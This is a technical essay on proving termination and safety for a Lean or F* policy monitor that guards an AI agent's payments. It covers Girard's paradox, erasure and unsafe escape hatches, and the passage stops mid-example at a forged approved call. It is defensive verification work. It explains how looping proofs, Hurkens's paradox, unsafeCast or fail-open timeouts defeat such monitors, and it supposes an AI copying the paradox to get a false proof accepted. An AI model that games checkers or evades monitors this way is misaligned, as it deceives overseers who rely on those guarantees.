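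*A dependently typed programming language with dynamic equality* (Lemay, 2022) describes a language that allows unrestricted recursion. In this language, a function that only calls itself can have any function type, and the same technique gives a "proof" of every proposition. Lemay still proves that well-typed programs never get stuck on a meaningless operation. He considers this a reasonable trade-off for a programming language, because endless loops are easy to detect when a program runs and people seem to rarely prove a falsehood by accident.

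That defence is weaker for control software, because nobody runs the proof of `neverAllowsForbidden`. The checker examines it once, and the engine runs without it. The loop is in the proof and not in `allows`, so the engine never hangs, and it approves every request, including forbidden ones.

*Combining Proofs and Programs in a Dependently Typed Language* (Casinghino, Sjöberg and Weirich, 2014) divides dependently typed languages into two traditions. Haskell and ATS are inconsistent as logics and allow programs that never terminate, while Rocq and Agda require termination to keep their logics consistent. The paper's design combines a terminating logic with an unrestricted programming language, which is one of several ways to allow nonterminating programs while keeping the logic consistent.

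### Two ways to show that a function ends

Before a logic can rely on a recursive function, something has to establish that the function ends. The simplest method is structural recursion, in which every recursive call receives a smaller part of the original input. This function adds up a list of payments:

```lean
def sum : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | payment :: rest => payment + sum rest
```

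The notation `payment :: rest` stands for a list whose first item is `payment` and whose other items form the list `rest`. For payments of 30, 20 and 10, the function computes 30 + `sum [20, 10]`, then 30 + 20 + `sum [10]`, then 30 + 20 + 10 + `sum []`, which is 60. Every list is finite and each call receives a shorter one, so the function must reach the empty list. Lean automatically identifies which argument shrinks. The kernel's version of the function uses a recursor, a basic operation that works through the parts of a value and always terminates.

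Many useful functions do not have this form. *Termination and Well-Founded Recursion*, a tutorial on Lean, gives the example of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The algorithm replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, and stops when the second number is 0. The remainder comes from a calculation, so a check that looks only for parts of the input does not recognize it as smaller. The programmer has to supply a reason:

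```lean
def gcd (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if h : b = 0 then a else gcd b (a % b)
termination_by b
decreasing_by exact Nat.mod_lt a (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero h)
```

Here `%` gives the remainder, and `termination_by b` names the measure, a quantity that must fall with every recursive call. The last line proves that it does, using the fact that the remainder after division by b is always less than b. For 48 and 18, the calls are:

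| Call | Calculation | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| gcd(48, 18) | 48 = 2 × 18 + 12 | 18 |
| gcd(18, 12) | 18 = 1 × 12 + 6 | 12 |
| gcd(12, 6) | 12 = 2 × 6 + 0 | 6 |
| gcd(6, 0) | The second number is 0, so the result is 6 | 0 |

A sequence of natural numbers cannot decrease forever. Mathematicians call an ordering with this property well-founded, so the method is called well-founded recursion. Only the measure has to decrease. For example, gcd(18, 48) first calls gcd(48, 18), which increases the first argument but decreases the second, which is the measure. Well-founded recursion covers far more functions than structural recursion, but Lean often takes much longer to compute with functions defined this way during proofs, because it also has to work through the termination proof.

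### Why every check rejects some programs that end

Both methods can fail on a function that clearly terminates. Lean's reference gives the example of a function that counts down from n by calling itself on n − 1 and stops at zero. If the code tests for zero with `n == 0`, which computes a Boolean, Lean fails to prove that n − 1 is less than n and rejects the function, but it finds the proof and accepts the function if the test is the proposition `n = 0`.

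Idris's termination checker rejects a standard version of quicksort. The function takes the first item of a list, divides the others into those that are smaller and those that are not, and sorts each group. Both groups are shorter than the original list, but the checker does not detect that filtering a list never makes it longer. It reports such functions as "possibly not terminating".

Better checkers accept more programs. For example, Idris 2 version 0.8.0 extended its check to look for smaller values inside other data. But no improvement can remove every wrong rejection, because of the halting problem. Suppose a function `halts(p, x)` always correctly determined whether program p ends on input x. A programmer could then write `contrary(p)`, which calls `halts(p, p)`, loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no.

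Suppose `contrary` runs on its own code. If it stops, `halts` wrongly returned no. If it loops, `halts` wrongly returned yes. So `halts` cannot exist. Neither can a termination check that accepts exactly the programs that end on every input, because it could be used to build `halts`. To find out whether p ends on x, one could submit a program that ignores its own input and runs p on x.

A termination check that never accepts a program that runs forever must therefore reject some programs that end. A programmer can still prove that a particular function ends, as with the measure for `gcd`.

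### What a total language can and cannot compute

Turner proposed a style of programming in which all computations terminate in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995), and developed the idea in *Total Functional Programming* (2004). But such a language is not Turing complete, so it cannot express every computation that an ordinary programming language can.

An interpreter for the language itself is one of the missing programs. Give a code number to every function in the language that turns a natural number into a natural number. Suppose the language also contained a total function `eval(k, n)`, which runs function number k on input n. A programmer could then define

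```
d(n) = eval(n, n) + 1
```

The function d is total, so it has a code number k. Then d(k) = eval(k, k) + 1 = d(k) + 1, which is impossible.

A sandbox that runs code written by an agent has a similar limit, since that code may never end. An interpreter written in a total language can run the code only up to a fixed number of steps, and must return either the result or a notice that the steps ran out. Requiring termination barely restricts a policy engine's decision procedure, because each decision has to end anyway. For software that must keep running, Turner distinguishes data, which is finite, from codata, which may be infinite.

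Total languages can still express very demanding computations. Lemay notes that Agda, Rocq and Lean can all define Ackermann's function, which grows extremely fast. In the usual two-argument form, its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. A policy check that provably terminates can therefore be too slow to use.

### A data type that takes functions from itself

Termination checks look for functions that call themselves, but a program can loop without any. The following definitions use only a data type and two ordinary functions:

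```lean
inductive Knot where
  | tie : (Knot → False) → Knot

def untie : Knot → False
  | .tie f => f (.tie f)

def absurdity : False := untie (.tie untie)
```

A value of type `Knot` contains a function that turns any `Knot` into a proof of False. `untie` takes a `Knot`, extracts its function, and applies that function to the same `Knot`. This makes `untie` itself a function from `Knot` to False, so `.tie untie` is a valid `Knot`. The last line applies `untie` to `.tie untie`. Evaluating that line extracts `untie` from `.tie untie` and applies it to `.tie untie`, which gives the original expression again.

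Proof assistants exclude such types with the positivity condition. They commonly use a strict form, which forbids a data type from appearing to the left of an arrow in the types of its constructors' arguments. `Knot` breaks this rule because its constructor takes a function of type `Knot → False`. A list is acceptable because it contains a shorter list and no function that accepts lists. A tree whose branches come from a function of type `Nat → Tree` is also acceptable because `Tree` appears only to the right of the arrow.

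The strict rule also excludes definitions in which the type being defined appears to the left of two arrows, as `T` does in `(T → Prop) → Prop`. These produce a loop less directly, but they lead to a contradiction in a logic like Lean's or Rocq's, where a proposition can quantify over all propositions, including itself.

The language that Casinghino and colleagues designed instead allows types like `Knot`, but only code in the programming part of the language can open their values. Proofs in the logical part can refer to such a value but cannot open it, so they cannot reproduce the argument above.

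### A universe that contains itself

In a dependently typed language, types are values and have types of their own. The type of `Nat` is `Type`, a universe, which means a type whose values are types. In the early 1970s, the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a system in which `Type` also has the type `Type`, and Jean-Yves Girard showed that it was inconsistent, as Lemay recounts.

Girard's paradox is related to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which contains itself exactly if it does not. A shorter version of Girard's argument is due to Antonius Hurkens, and donovancrichton (2022), in *Hurken's Paradox in Idris*, writes it out as a program. Its central definitions are, with simplified names:

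```idris
P : Type -> Type
P x = x -> Type

U : Type
U = (x : Type) -> (P (P x) -> x) -> P (P x)
```

`P x` is the type of properties of values of type `x`. `U` is a type of functions that each take any type `x` as their first argument. Because `Type` has type `Type`, `x` can be `U` itself, and the program applies a value of type `U` to `U`. It uses this self-reference to construct a proposition `D`, proves both `D` and "not `D`", and combines the two proofs into a value of type `Void`. Its last line proves that True equals False.

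The program begins by requiring every definition to be total. This does not help, because no function calls itself and the file declares no data types. Evaluating the proof of `Void` still never finishes.

Lean, Rocq, Agda and F* avoid the paradox with an infinite series of universes. `Type 0` has the type `Type 1`, which has the type `Type 2`, and so on. A type that refers to every type in `Type 0` belongs to `Type 1`. In such a system, `U` would belong to `Type 1`, but its functions would accept only types from `Type 0`, so the checker would reject applying one of them to `U`. The *Universe polymorphism* chapter of Rocq's manual applies the same rule to a type of algebraic structures. If their underlying types come from universe u, the type of all such structures belongs to universe u + 1.

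Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, formalizes the paradox in a file titled *Girard's paradox*. Lean does not allow `Type` to have the type `Type`, so the file assumes rules that would have the same effect and derives a contradiction from them.

There is also evidence that numbered universes work. *Normalisation for First-Class Universe Levels* (Danielsson, Favier and Kubánek, 2026) proves that every computation reaches a final form in a type theory with universe levels inspired by Agda's. An endless proof like Hurkens's therefore cannot exist in that theory. The theory models only part of Agda, so the result does not cover the whole language.

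### Which languages block which route

The table describes the languages as they behave by default. Most of them also let a programmer switch some of these checks off.

| Language | Rejects endless recursion in proofs | Rejects data types like `Knot` | Rejects a universe that contains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, Rocq, Agda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F* | Yes, in total code | Yes, in total code | Yes |
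| Idris 2 | Only if the programmer requires totality | Only if the programmer requires totality | No |
| Haskell | No | No | No |

Idris 2 is the entry most likely to mislead, because Haskell is not presented as a proof assistant. The Idris 2 project page lists universe levels among the missing features, with a warning to bear this in mind "when you think you've proved something". Idris 1 had them, according to a participant in the forum thread *Comparing Dependent Haskell and Idris2*, and the highlights of the Idris 2 0.8.0 release do not mention their return. The documentation also advises against relying on the totality checker for proofs yet, because it may still accept functions that are not total.

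A participant in the same thread argues that Girard's paradox almost never comes up in practical work. That is plausible for honest mistakes, since nobody is likely to write Hurkens's argument by accident. But an AI system whose only goal is to get the checker to accept its proof could copy the argument, because a complete version is available online.

### What happens when the compiler deletes a proof

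So far, an endless proof has made a theorem worthless without affecting type safety. That can change when the compiler removes the proof from the program. Proofs usually have no effect on a program's results, so compilers delete them to save time and memory, a step known as erasure. Idris 2 makes erasure visible in its types, as Idris' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. In the following example, the 0 marks an argument that the compiler will erase:

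```idris
convert : (0 same : a = b) -> a -> b
convert Refl x = x

wrong : Nat = String
wrong = wrong

text : String
text = convert wrong 40
```

`convert` takes a proof that two types are equal and uses it to turn a value of one type into a value of the other. A finished equality proof can only be `Refl`. If the types really are equal, the value needs no change, so `convert` returns it as it is. `wrong` is declared as a proof that numbers and text are the same type, but its definition is a loop. Idris accepts it because it does not require definitions to be total by default.

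If the program had to evaluate the proof first, it would run `wrong` forever and `text` would never receive a value. The program would hang, but it would still be type-safe. Once the compiler has deleted the proof, `convert` returns 40 without running `wrong`, and the rest of the program treats the number as text. Depending on the compiler, the result may be an error message, nonsense or a read from an unrelated part of memory.

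A tutorial from the Idris Community shows how a proof of `Void` that never terminates can be used to write a function that converts a value of any type to any other type. The totality checker would normally reject such a proof, so the tutorial uses an escape hatch to bypass the check.

Suppose a policy engine's payment function accepts only a payment that comes with a proof that the policy permits it. If someone supplies a proof that recurses forever, the program hangs before paying if it evaluates the proof, but pays immediately if the compiler has erased it.

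Haskell has both unrestricted recursion and a universe that contains itself, but it avoids this danger by limiting what its compiler erases. A participant in *Comparing Dependent Haskell and Idris2* quotes Richard Eisenberg's explanation that the erased proofs belong to a very restricted language with no recursion. They therefore cannot contain a loop that passes as a proof that two different types are equal. A programmer can still write an endless equality proof in ordinary Haskell code, but the program must evaluate that proof before using the equality, so it hangs.

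Lean and Rocq can erase every proof from the compiled program because their termination checks rule out proofs that loop forever. A programmer who bypasses these checks therefore puts both the logic and the running program at risk.

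## How can control software that never stops be verified?

A monitor that guards an AI agent should run for as long as the agent does. It reads a request, decides, acts on the decision and waits for the next request. In Lean, a monitor for a budget of 100 could look like this:

```lean
def step (spent request : Nat) : Nat × Bool :=
  if spent + request ≤ 100 then (spent + request, true)
  else (spent, false)

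partial def serve (spent : Nat) : IO Unit := do
  let request ← receive
  let (newSpent, allowed) := step spent request
  if allowed then pay request else refuse request
  serve newSpent
```

`receive` waits for a request, `pay` makes a payment and `refuse` turns a request down. `IO Unit` is the type of programs that interact with the outside world and return no useful value. `step` is total, but `serve` calls itself at the end of every round and never returns. Without the word `partial`, Lean would reject `serve`, because no measure falls in every round. The remaining budget, for example, falls after an approved payment but stays the same after a refusal.

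Rocq programmers have the same difficulty. *While Loops in Coq* (Nowak and Rusu, 2023) points out that proving a loop terminates is often hard, and is impossible if the loop never ends.

The several ways around this differ in how much of the loop the logic can describe. Two theorems are useful for comparing them. The first is that the monitor dispatches no forbidden call, which here means that total payments never exceed 100. The second is that every request receives an answer within n steps. Strictly speaking, the deadline makes the second theorem a safety property too, but its proof has the same difficulty as a liveness proof, because it must show that an answer arrives, not just that any answer is correct.

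### A proved step inside an unproved loop

The simplest method is to prove theorems about `step` and leave `serve` unproved. The same induction as for `approve` shows that the total stays within the budget over any finite sequence of calls, provided each call receives the total that the previous one returned. LEANGUARD likewise has a theorem about each decision and an unproved runtime around it.

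The induction assumes that the loop passes the totals on correctly. Suppose the last line of `serve` were `serve spent` instead of `serve newSpent`. The ledger would stay at 60, and the monitor would approve every request for 30. After three such payments the true total would be 150, although every theorem about `step` would still hold. The method works well for a five-line loop, which a reviewer can check by eye. Real loops also have to handle timeouts, retries and several agents at once, so the reviewer has more to check.

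### A step budget

The loop becomes total if it receives a number that falls by one in each round. Programmers call this number fuel:

```lean
def serveFor : Nat → Nat → IO Unit
  | 0, _ => pure ()
  | fuel + 1, spent => do
    let request ← receive
    let (newSpent, allowed) := step spent request
    if allowed then pay request else refuse request
    serveFor fuel newSpent
```

Lean accepts this as structural recursion on the fuel. With 10¹² units of fuel and 1,000 requests per second, the monitor would run for almost 32 years. When the fuel runs out, another program has to restart the monitor with the current ledger. If the ledger restarted from zero, the agent would get a new budget.

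To prove the safety theorem, a programmer models `receive` as reading from a list and `pay` as adding to a record, and uses induction on the fuel. The theorem holds for every amount of fuel. It also covers the endless loop with the same body, because any overspending would happen in some round, and a run with enough fuel would include that round. Unlike a theorem about `step` alone, this one fails if the loop passes the wrong total to the next round.

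Fuel can also limit the work on a single decision, in which case the monitor must treat running out of fuel as a refusal. The type checker for Casinghino and colleagues' language has a similar limit. It stops with an error if an expression has not reached its final form after 1,000 steps, but a programmer can set a higher limit in the proof.

The drawback is that fuel appears in every theorem about the function. For example, the programmer usually has to prove that extra fuel never changes an answer the function has already found.

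### An endless stream of answers

Instead of limiting the loop, a language can allow infinite results. Corecursion defines such a result piece by piece. In the following sketch, the requests form an endless stream and the function returns an endless stream of verdicts:

```text
verdicts spent (request :: rest) = allowed :: verdicts newSpent rest
  where (newSpent, allowed) = step spent request
```

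If 60 is already spent and the requests are for 30, 70 and 10, the first three verdicts are yes, no and yes. The function never finishes, but it produces each verdict after a finite amount of work. Such a definition is called productive, and productivity replaces termination as the requirement. Rocq and Agda can check productivity by requiring each corecursive call to appear directly inside a piece of output, as the call to `verdicts` does here.

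Suppose the function listed only the approved payments. It would produce 30 and 10, bringing the total to 100. If every later request were for a positive amount, the function would search forever for a third payment. The check rejects this definition because the function might never produce its next item. Like termination checks, the check also rejects some definitions that are productive.

Productivity guarantees that an answer eventually arrives if input keeps arriving, but it sets no limit on how long the answer takes. A productive function may read the second request before it answers the first. If the agent waits for the first answer before it sends anything else, both programs wait forever.

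Lean has no coinductive types, which would contain such streams, but it does have coinductive predicates, which are propositions about endless behaviour. One example in its reference manual states that an infinite sequence of steps starts from a given value. To prove it, a programmer chooses a property and shows that every value with this property has a next step to another value with the property. For the monitor, the property could be that the total is at most 100. From any such total, the monitor can refuse a request for 101 and keep the same total, so its rules always allow another step. This proof does not cover the compiled loop.

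### Delays and interactions as data

Another approach represents a computation that may never end as a piece of data. In the delay monad, which Casinghino and colleagues attribute to Venanzio Capretta, a computation is either `now x`, a finished result, or `later d`, one step followed by the rest of the computation. (A monad is a standard interface for chaining computations that have some extra feature, such as delay, failure or input.)

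The monitor in the earlier example adds up a chain of past payments. Payment 2 is for 40 and refers back to payment 1, which is for 20 and has no predecessor. The calculation is `later (later (now 60))`, where each `later` is a delay. If a corrupted payment 1 refers to itself, the calculation is an endless series of `later`. Both are legitimate values, so the logic stays consistent, and a programmer can prove that a calculation contains at most n delays.

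Casinghino and colleagues list several drawbacks. Programmers must write such code with special operations. Two calculations that give the same result after different numbers of steps count as unequal, so proofs need a looser notion of equality that ignores the number of steps. The method supports recursive functions but not unrestricted recursive data types.

The delay monad is a poor description of the monitor as a whole. A correct monitor and one that approves everything both run forever without a final result, so both are the same endless series of `later`. Interaction trees, which researchers developed for Rocq, solve this by recording the program's actions too. A node in the tree is a final result, a silent step or an action, and after an action there is one branch for each possible response:

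```text
serve spent =
  Receive, then for each possible request:
    if spent + request ≤ 100
      then Pay request,    then serve (spent + request)
      else Refuse request, then serve spent
```

The safety theorem is now that the amounts in the `Pay` nodes along any path through the tree never add up to more than 100. Passing on the old total would make this theorem false, so nobody could prove it. The second theorem is that every `Receive` node has a `Pay` or `Refuse` node at most n nodes later. The tree only describes the actions, so a separate program has to carry them out. That program belongs to the trusted computing base unless it has its own proof.

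### Languages that separate terminating code from the rest

F* lets programmers write the loop directly. The type of each function includes its effect, such as `Tot` for a total function or `Dv` for one that may diverge, which means run forever. `Dv` code can call `Tot` code, but a proof cannot rely on `Dv` code. In F*, the monitor is:

```fstar
let rec serve (spent : nat{spent <= 100}) : Dv unit =
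  let request = receive () in
  if spent + request <= 100
  then (pay request; serve (spent + request))
  else (refuse request; serve spent)
```

The type `nat{spent <= 100}` contains only numbers up to 100. F* must prove that every recursive call passes such a number, and it would reject the program if someone removed the "if". It would still accept `serve spent` after a payment, because 60 is also at most 100. To catch that mistake, the types of `pay` and `serve` would have to connect the ledger with the payments actually made. The type of a `Dv` function can also specify a property of its result, but that property is guaranteed only if the function returns, so it guarantees nothing about a monitor that never returns.

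In Zombie, the Trellys project's language, a programmer marks each definition as `log` (terminating) or `prog` (unrestricted). Casinghino and colleagues give the example of a division function that subtracts repeatedly and loops forever if the divisor is zero. This function must be marked `prog`, but `log` proofs can still refer to it. One proves that dividing 6 by 3 gives 2, and another proves that the result is at most the original number if the divisor is not zero. When their paper appeared in 2014, F* could not express the first theorem because its types could contain finished values but not expressions that still had to run.

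Proofs in Zombie can use only a finite number of evaluation steps, so they cannot show that division by zero runs forever. The language also has no general induction rule for nonterminating programs. In such cases the authors recommend that the program return evidence with its result. Their example is a solver that searches for values that make a logical formula true. It may never finish, but any solution it returns comes with a `log` proof that the solution is correct. It provides no proof when it reports that there is no solution, so that answer could be wrong.

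A monitor never returns, but its `pay` function can require a `log` proof that the policy permits each request. The monitor's unrestricted loop then cannot call `pay` without such a proof. Casinghino and colleagues used Rocq to check a proof that the logical (`log`) part of Zombie's core language is consistent. That proof leaves out some of Zombie's features, including its general data types.

### What `partial` does in Lean

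The word `partial` hides a function's definition from Lean's logic, so the function needs no termination proof. According to Lean's reference, the system treats a function such as `serve` as follows:

1. The kernel checks the body on the assumption that `serve` already exists and has its declared type.
2. The kernel checks that `serve` is a function and that its result type is inhabited, which means that it contains at least one value. `IO Unit` qualifies because it contains the program that does nothing.
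3. The kernel discards the body and keeps only an opaque constant, a name with a type and no visible definition.
4. The compiler translates the original body, including the loop, into code that runs.

The second check keeps the logic sound. In *Usage of partial functions in total function*, a discussion Reddy (2024) started, another participant suggests trying `partial def whoops : False := whoops`. Lean rejects it because `False` has no values. The type of `serve`, by contrast, contains at least one ordinary function, the one that always returns the program that does nothing. Any theorem about the opaque constant `serve` must hold for every function of its type, including this one, so adding the constant cannot produce a contradiction.

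For the same reason, nobody can prove anything about the behaviour of `serve` beyond what its type implies. A theorem that it never overspends would have to hold for every function from numbers to `IO Unit` programs, including one that pays out everything. Lean hides a partial function's definition even if the function always ends. *Why can't we reason about general recursion?* (Bradley, 2025) describes a partial function that returns its input if it is even and otherwise calls itself on the next number. It makes at most one recursive call, but Lean cannot prove that it equals a second function with the same body.

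Theorems can still mention partial functions. Lean's reference defines a partial function `nextPrime` and two other functions that build the same sentence around its result in different ways. Lean proves that these two functions always return the same sentence, although it cannot prove that `nextPrime` returns a prime.

The types of other functions also still apply, because the kernel checks the body before discarding it. As in Zombie, `pay` can require a proof that the payment fits the budget. A partial loop then cannot call `pay` without a proof or use its own recursion to fake one, because its result type must be inhabited. This is the most practical way to get a safety guarantee from a partial loop. But if the proof concerns only the number in `spent`, the loop can still pass on the old total by mistake.

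### The infinite loop of 2022

Lean does not mark functions that call a partial function. James Gallicchio noticed this in October 2022 and tried to exploit it with a function like this:

```lean
def countForever : Nat := Id.run do
  let mut total := 0
  while true do
    total := total + 1
  return total
```

Lean accepted the definition without the word `partial`. Gallicchio (2022), in *how to tell if defs rely on partial defs?*, tried to prove that the result equals itself plus one. This is false for every natural number, so proving it would give a proof of False. The attempt failed because `while` relied at the time on a partial function in Lean's library, whose definition could not be used in the proof.

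Mario Carneiro replied that partial definitions are "intentionally not viral". Adding an opaque constant does not make anything new provable, so callers do not need a warning to keep the logic sound. The attempted proof had assumed that a partial function satisfies its own defining equation, which Carneiro said is generally false. He added that a list of dependencies would not show whether a function terminates, because a function marked `partial` may still always terminate. Lean's `unsafe` marker does spread to every caller.

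An auditor can't assume that a function without the word `partial` will stop, because Lean checks the recursion in each definition separately. Reddy asked about a program that prints files. The function that goes through the list of files isn't marked `partial` because the list is finite, but for each file it calls a `partial` function that reads until the input ends.

The command `#print opaques`, from an additional library, lists the opaque and partial definitions that a function depends on. A participant demonstrates it in the thread *Absence of termination not detected with Id.run do*, which Boisgérault (2025) started. The list also includes opaque functions unrelated to loops, such as those for basic input and output, so someone has to sort through it.

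According to the same thread, Lean's compiler may assume that a function without side effects terminates. In the thread's example, a function is written to count forever, ignore the result and return 0. The compiled program returned 0 immediately because the compiler had removed the unused loop. A programmer who wanted the monitor to hang on a corrupted ledger could therefore not rely on such a loop to prevent the next payment.

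### Partial functions with a provable equation

In early 2025 Lean gained `partial_fixpoint`, which Breitner (2025), in *McCarthy 91 function using partial_fixpoint*, described as new that February. It lets a programmer define some functions without a termination proof and still reason about them. Here it is used to add up the chain of payments:

```lean
def spentUpTo (amount previous : Nat → Nat)
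    (id total : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if id = 0 then some total
  else spentUpTo amount previous (previous id) (total + amount id)
partial_fixpoint
```

A value of type `Option Nat` is either `some n`, where `n` is a natural number, or `none`. For the valid chain above, the function starts at payment 2 with a total of 0, moves to payment 1 with a total of 40, then reaches 0 with a total of 60 and returns `some 60`.

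Lean has to show that at least one function satisfies the defining equation, and it does so for two groups of definitions. In the first, the result type has at least one value and every recursive call is a tail call, so the function returns the result of the call unchanged. If the calls end, the final one determines the result. If they never end, assigning them all the same arbitrary value satisfies the equation. Lean's reference gives the example of a search for the least number that passes a test. If no number passes, 42 or any other number would satisfy the equation as the result.

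This also explains why a function that counts forever is harmless. The reference defines `loop x` as `loop (x + 1)`, which Lean accepts because the equation only requires all the results to be equal. Lean rejects the contradictory definition `loop n = 1 + loop n` because it adds 1 to the result of the recursive call.

The second group contains functions that return values in a suitable monad, such as `Option`. These can do more with the result of a recursive call if they use the monad's own operations. Lean's construction resembles fuel without a limit. It starts with a function that returns `none` for every input and repeatedly substitutes the latest version for the recursive calls. Each round can add answers but never changes an existing one. If an input never receives an answer, its result is `none`. Casinghino and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, which Yves Bertot and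 Vladimir Komendantsky developed for Rocq.

For functions that return an `Option`, Lean also generates a partial correctness theorem. It lets a programmer prove that every answer has some property by assuming that the answers of recursive calls have it. For example, `spentUpTo` never returns less than the total it was given. If `id` is 0, it returns that total. Otherwise it passes a total at least as large to a recursive call, and by assumption the answer is no smaller than the total passed. The proof works even if the chain is circular.

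In the thread *reasoning about the outcome of `partial_fixpoint`* (Protzenko, 2025), Son Ho applies the theorem to a function that examines every second coin flip until it finds heads. He proves that if the function returns a position, the coin at that position shows heads. He could not have proved that it returns, because the coins may all show tails. His own project needs a result type that distinguishes success, failure and divergence. Lean did not generate the theorem for that type, so he derived it from a more general induction rule that Lean provides. Separating failure from divergence is useful in a policy engine, where an error and a missing answer need different responses.

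The induction rule works only for properties that are also true of an endless loop. It can prove that every answer is correct, because that is true of a loop that gives no answers. To prove that the monitor answers, the programmer needs a separate argument, such as a proof that the chain gets shorter.

Proofs that rely on the value `none` can also be misleading. Suppose the monitor refuses a request whenever `spentUpTo` returns `none`. One can then prove in Lean that a circular ledger leads to a refusal. But the compiled program runs the original loop, so it never finishes on a circular ledger and never refuses the request.

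### Loops written with `while`

Lean's `while` loops remained opaque for longer. Arnez (2025) showed in *open `Lean.Loop` / `repeat` and `while` notation to proofs* that, in most monads, these loops can be defined with a provable equation. In November of that year, Bentkamp (2025) was still asking how to prove anything about them in *Verifying while loops (with mvcgen)*.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0 (2026-06-13)* (2026), existing `while` and `repeat` loops now use a new function, `whileM`, without any change to the source code. In each round, `whileM` runs the loop body, which returns either a new state for the next round or a final result. According to *Init.Internal.Order.While*, a page of Lean's library documentation, programmers can replace such a loop with one round followed by the same loop. This rule holds for a broad class of monads and does not require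 a termination proof.

The release also lets the Lean tactic `mvcgen` verify loops. The programmer supplies an invariant, a statement that remains true from round to round, and a measure that decreases each round. This suits a loop within a single decision, such as one that tries each rule in turn. The monitor's outer loop has no decreasing measure, so the programmer has to use the one-round equation or another method. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc1 (2026-08-10)* (2026), a release candidate, has `requires`, `ensures` and `invariant` clauses for writing such conditions beside the code.

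### The two theorems compared

| Method | No forbidden call is dispatched | Every request is answered within n steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total step function, unproved loop | Proved if the loop passes on the state and obeys each verdict | Provable for the step if the model counts steps; the loop is trusted |
| Fuel | Proved for the loop too, at every amount of fuel | Yes for a decision with fuel n, if running out counts as a refusal |
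| Corecursion | Proved for the whole stream of verdicts | Productivity gives only "eventually"; the limit needs its own proof |
| Delay monad | Suits single decisions, not the loop | Provable for a decision, by counting delays |
| Interaction trees | Proved for the loop and the order of its actions | Provable, by counting nodes between request and answer |
| F* with `Dv` | As far as the types of the loop and of `pay` express it | Not for `Dv` code |
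| Zombie | As far as `pay` demands evidence | Not for the `prog` loop in general |
| Lean's `partial` | As far as `pay` demands evidence | No |
| Lean's `partial_fixpoint` | Proved for any answer that the function returns | Not by partial correctness; needs a separate argument |

Safety is always the easier of the two to prove. For a payment monitor, a total step function and a `pay` function that requires evidence give most of the benefit for little effort. Interaction trees are worth the extra work when the order of actions matters or the loop is too complicated to review.

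### Why a total function may still be too slow

Totality guarantees an answer after some finite time, which may be longer than anyone can wait. Suppose a policy forbids an agent from splitting one large payment into several small ones, and the monitor checks every combination of 60 recent payments. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations (about 1.2 × 10¹⁸), so at a billion per second the check takes up to 36 years. Lean still accepts the function without a separate termination proof, because it recurses structurally on a finite list.

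An ordinary correctness theorem cannot show that a function is too slow, because it describes only the function's results, and a fast function and a slow one with the same results satisfy the same specification. To prove a time limit, the programmer has to make the steps visible, for instance by returning a count with each answer or by using the delay monad. The theorem then covers only the steps that the programmer remembered to count.

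Even an accurate count of steps does not determine how many seconds the monitor will take, because the monitor may wait for a database, for memory or for its turn on a busy processor. A deployed system therefore needs a timer outside the monitor. A proof about the number of steps helps developers choose a deadline that the monitor will normally meet.

### When the monitor hangs

If the monitor misses its deadline, the program that called it either blocks the action (the system fails closed) or lets it through (the system fails open). LEANGUARD's runtime fails closed, because it waits for an "allow".

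If a system fails open, meaning that it lets a call run when the monitor doesn't answer in time, a slow monitor is a safety problem. An attacker who finds a request that keeps the monitor busy can get a forbidden payment through. The safety theorem about the monitor remains true, because the monitor never approved the payment. To prove the more important claim that no forbidden call runs, we must also assume that the caller treats no answer as a refusal.

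A system that fails closed keeps its safety guarantee but stops working. The same attacker can block every legitimate request, and an operator who turns off the monitor to restore service removes the protection. Restarting the monitor is better, but it can lose track of earlier payments. Suppose `serve` pays 30 and hangs before the new total of 90 is saved. If the monitor restarts with 60, it will approve another payment of 40, and the true total will be 130. The monitor should therefore save the new total before `serve` pays.

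For software that steers a machine, blocking the next action may not be safe either. The car in the Vehicle example, with position readings of 1 and then 1.5 units from the centre of the road, is drifting half a unit per step. If the controller hangs and the wind stays the same, the car crosses the edge, 3 units from the centre, on the fourth step. The system therefore needs a fallback that acts, such as a simple controller that brakes, and a separate proof that the fallback responds in time.

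## What do unchecked coercions and other escape hatches do to a proof?

Lean accepts the monitor loop `serve` because it is marked `partial`. This keyword relies on escape hatches, which are language features that let a programmer skip or override a check. When Rossel (2021), in *Understanding partial*, asked how partial functions work, another Lean user explained that Lean creates an opaque constant for the logic and an `unsafe` definition, containing the real loop, for the compiler. The compiled program runs the `unsafe` definition wherever the source code mentions the constant. This is safe because Lean always combines the two in the same way and checks that the constant's type has a value. Programmers can also use these features directly, with less protection.

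An escape hatch can do three kinds of damage:

- It can break the logic, so that the checker accepts a proof of a false statement.
- It can break memory safety, the guarantee that a program reads and writes only memory that belongs to the data it is working on. Without it, the program may crash, return nonsense or give an attacker a way in.
- It can break the match between the definition in the proofs and the code that runs. The theorems are still true, but they describe a different program.

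### A type of approved calls

A policy engine can use a dependent type to ensure that no call goes out without permission. In this Lean example, a call is a payment, and the policy permits payments of up to 40:

```lean
def permits (amount : Nat) : Bool := decide (amount ≤ 40)

structure ApprovedCall where
  amount : Nat
  evidence : permits amount = true

def dispatch (call : ApprovedCall) : IO Unit := pay call.amount

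def handle (amount : Nat) : IO Unit :=
  if h : permits amount = true then dispatch ⟨amount, h⟩
  else refuse amount
```

An `ApprovedCall` consists of an amount and a proof that the policy permits it. `handle` tests the amount, and if the test succeeds, `h` is the proof. Nobody can build an `ApprovedCall` for 70 by ordinary means, because `permits 70` is false, so `permits 70 = true` has no proof. If `dispatch` is the only function that calls `pay`, no payment above 40 can go out. The compiler erases the proof, so in the running program an `ApprovedCall` is just a number.

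An unchecked coercion makes the type checker treat a value of one type as a value of another, without evidence. Lean's version is `unsafeCast`:

```lean
unsafe def forged : ApprovedCall := unsafeCast (70 : Nat)
```

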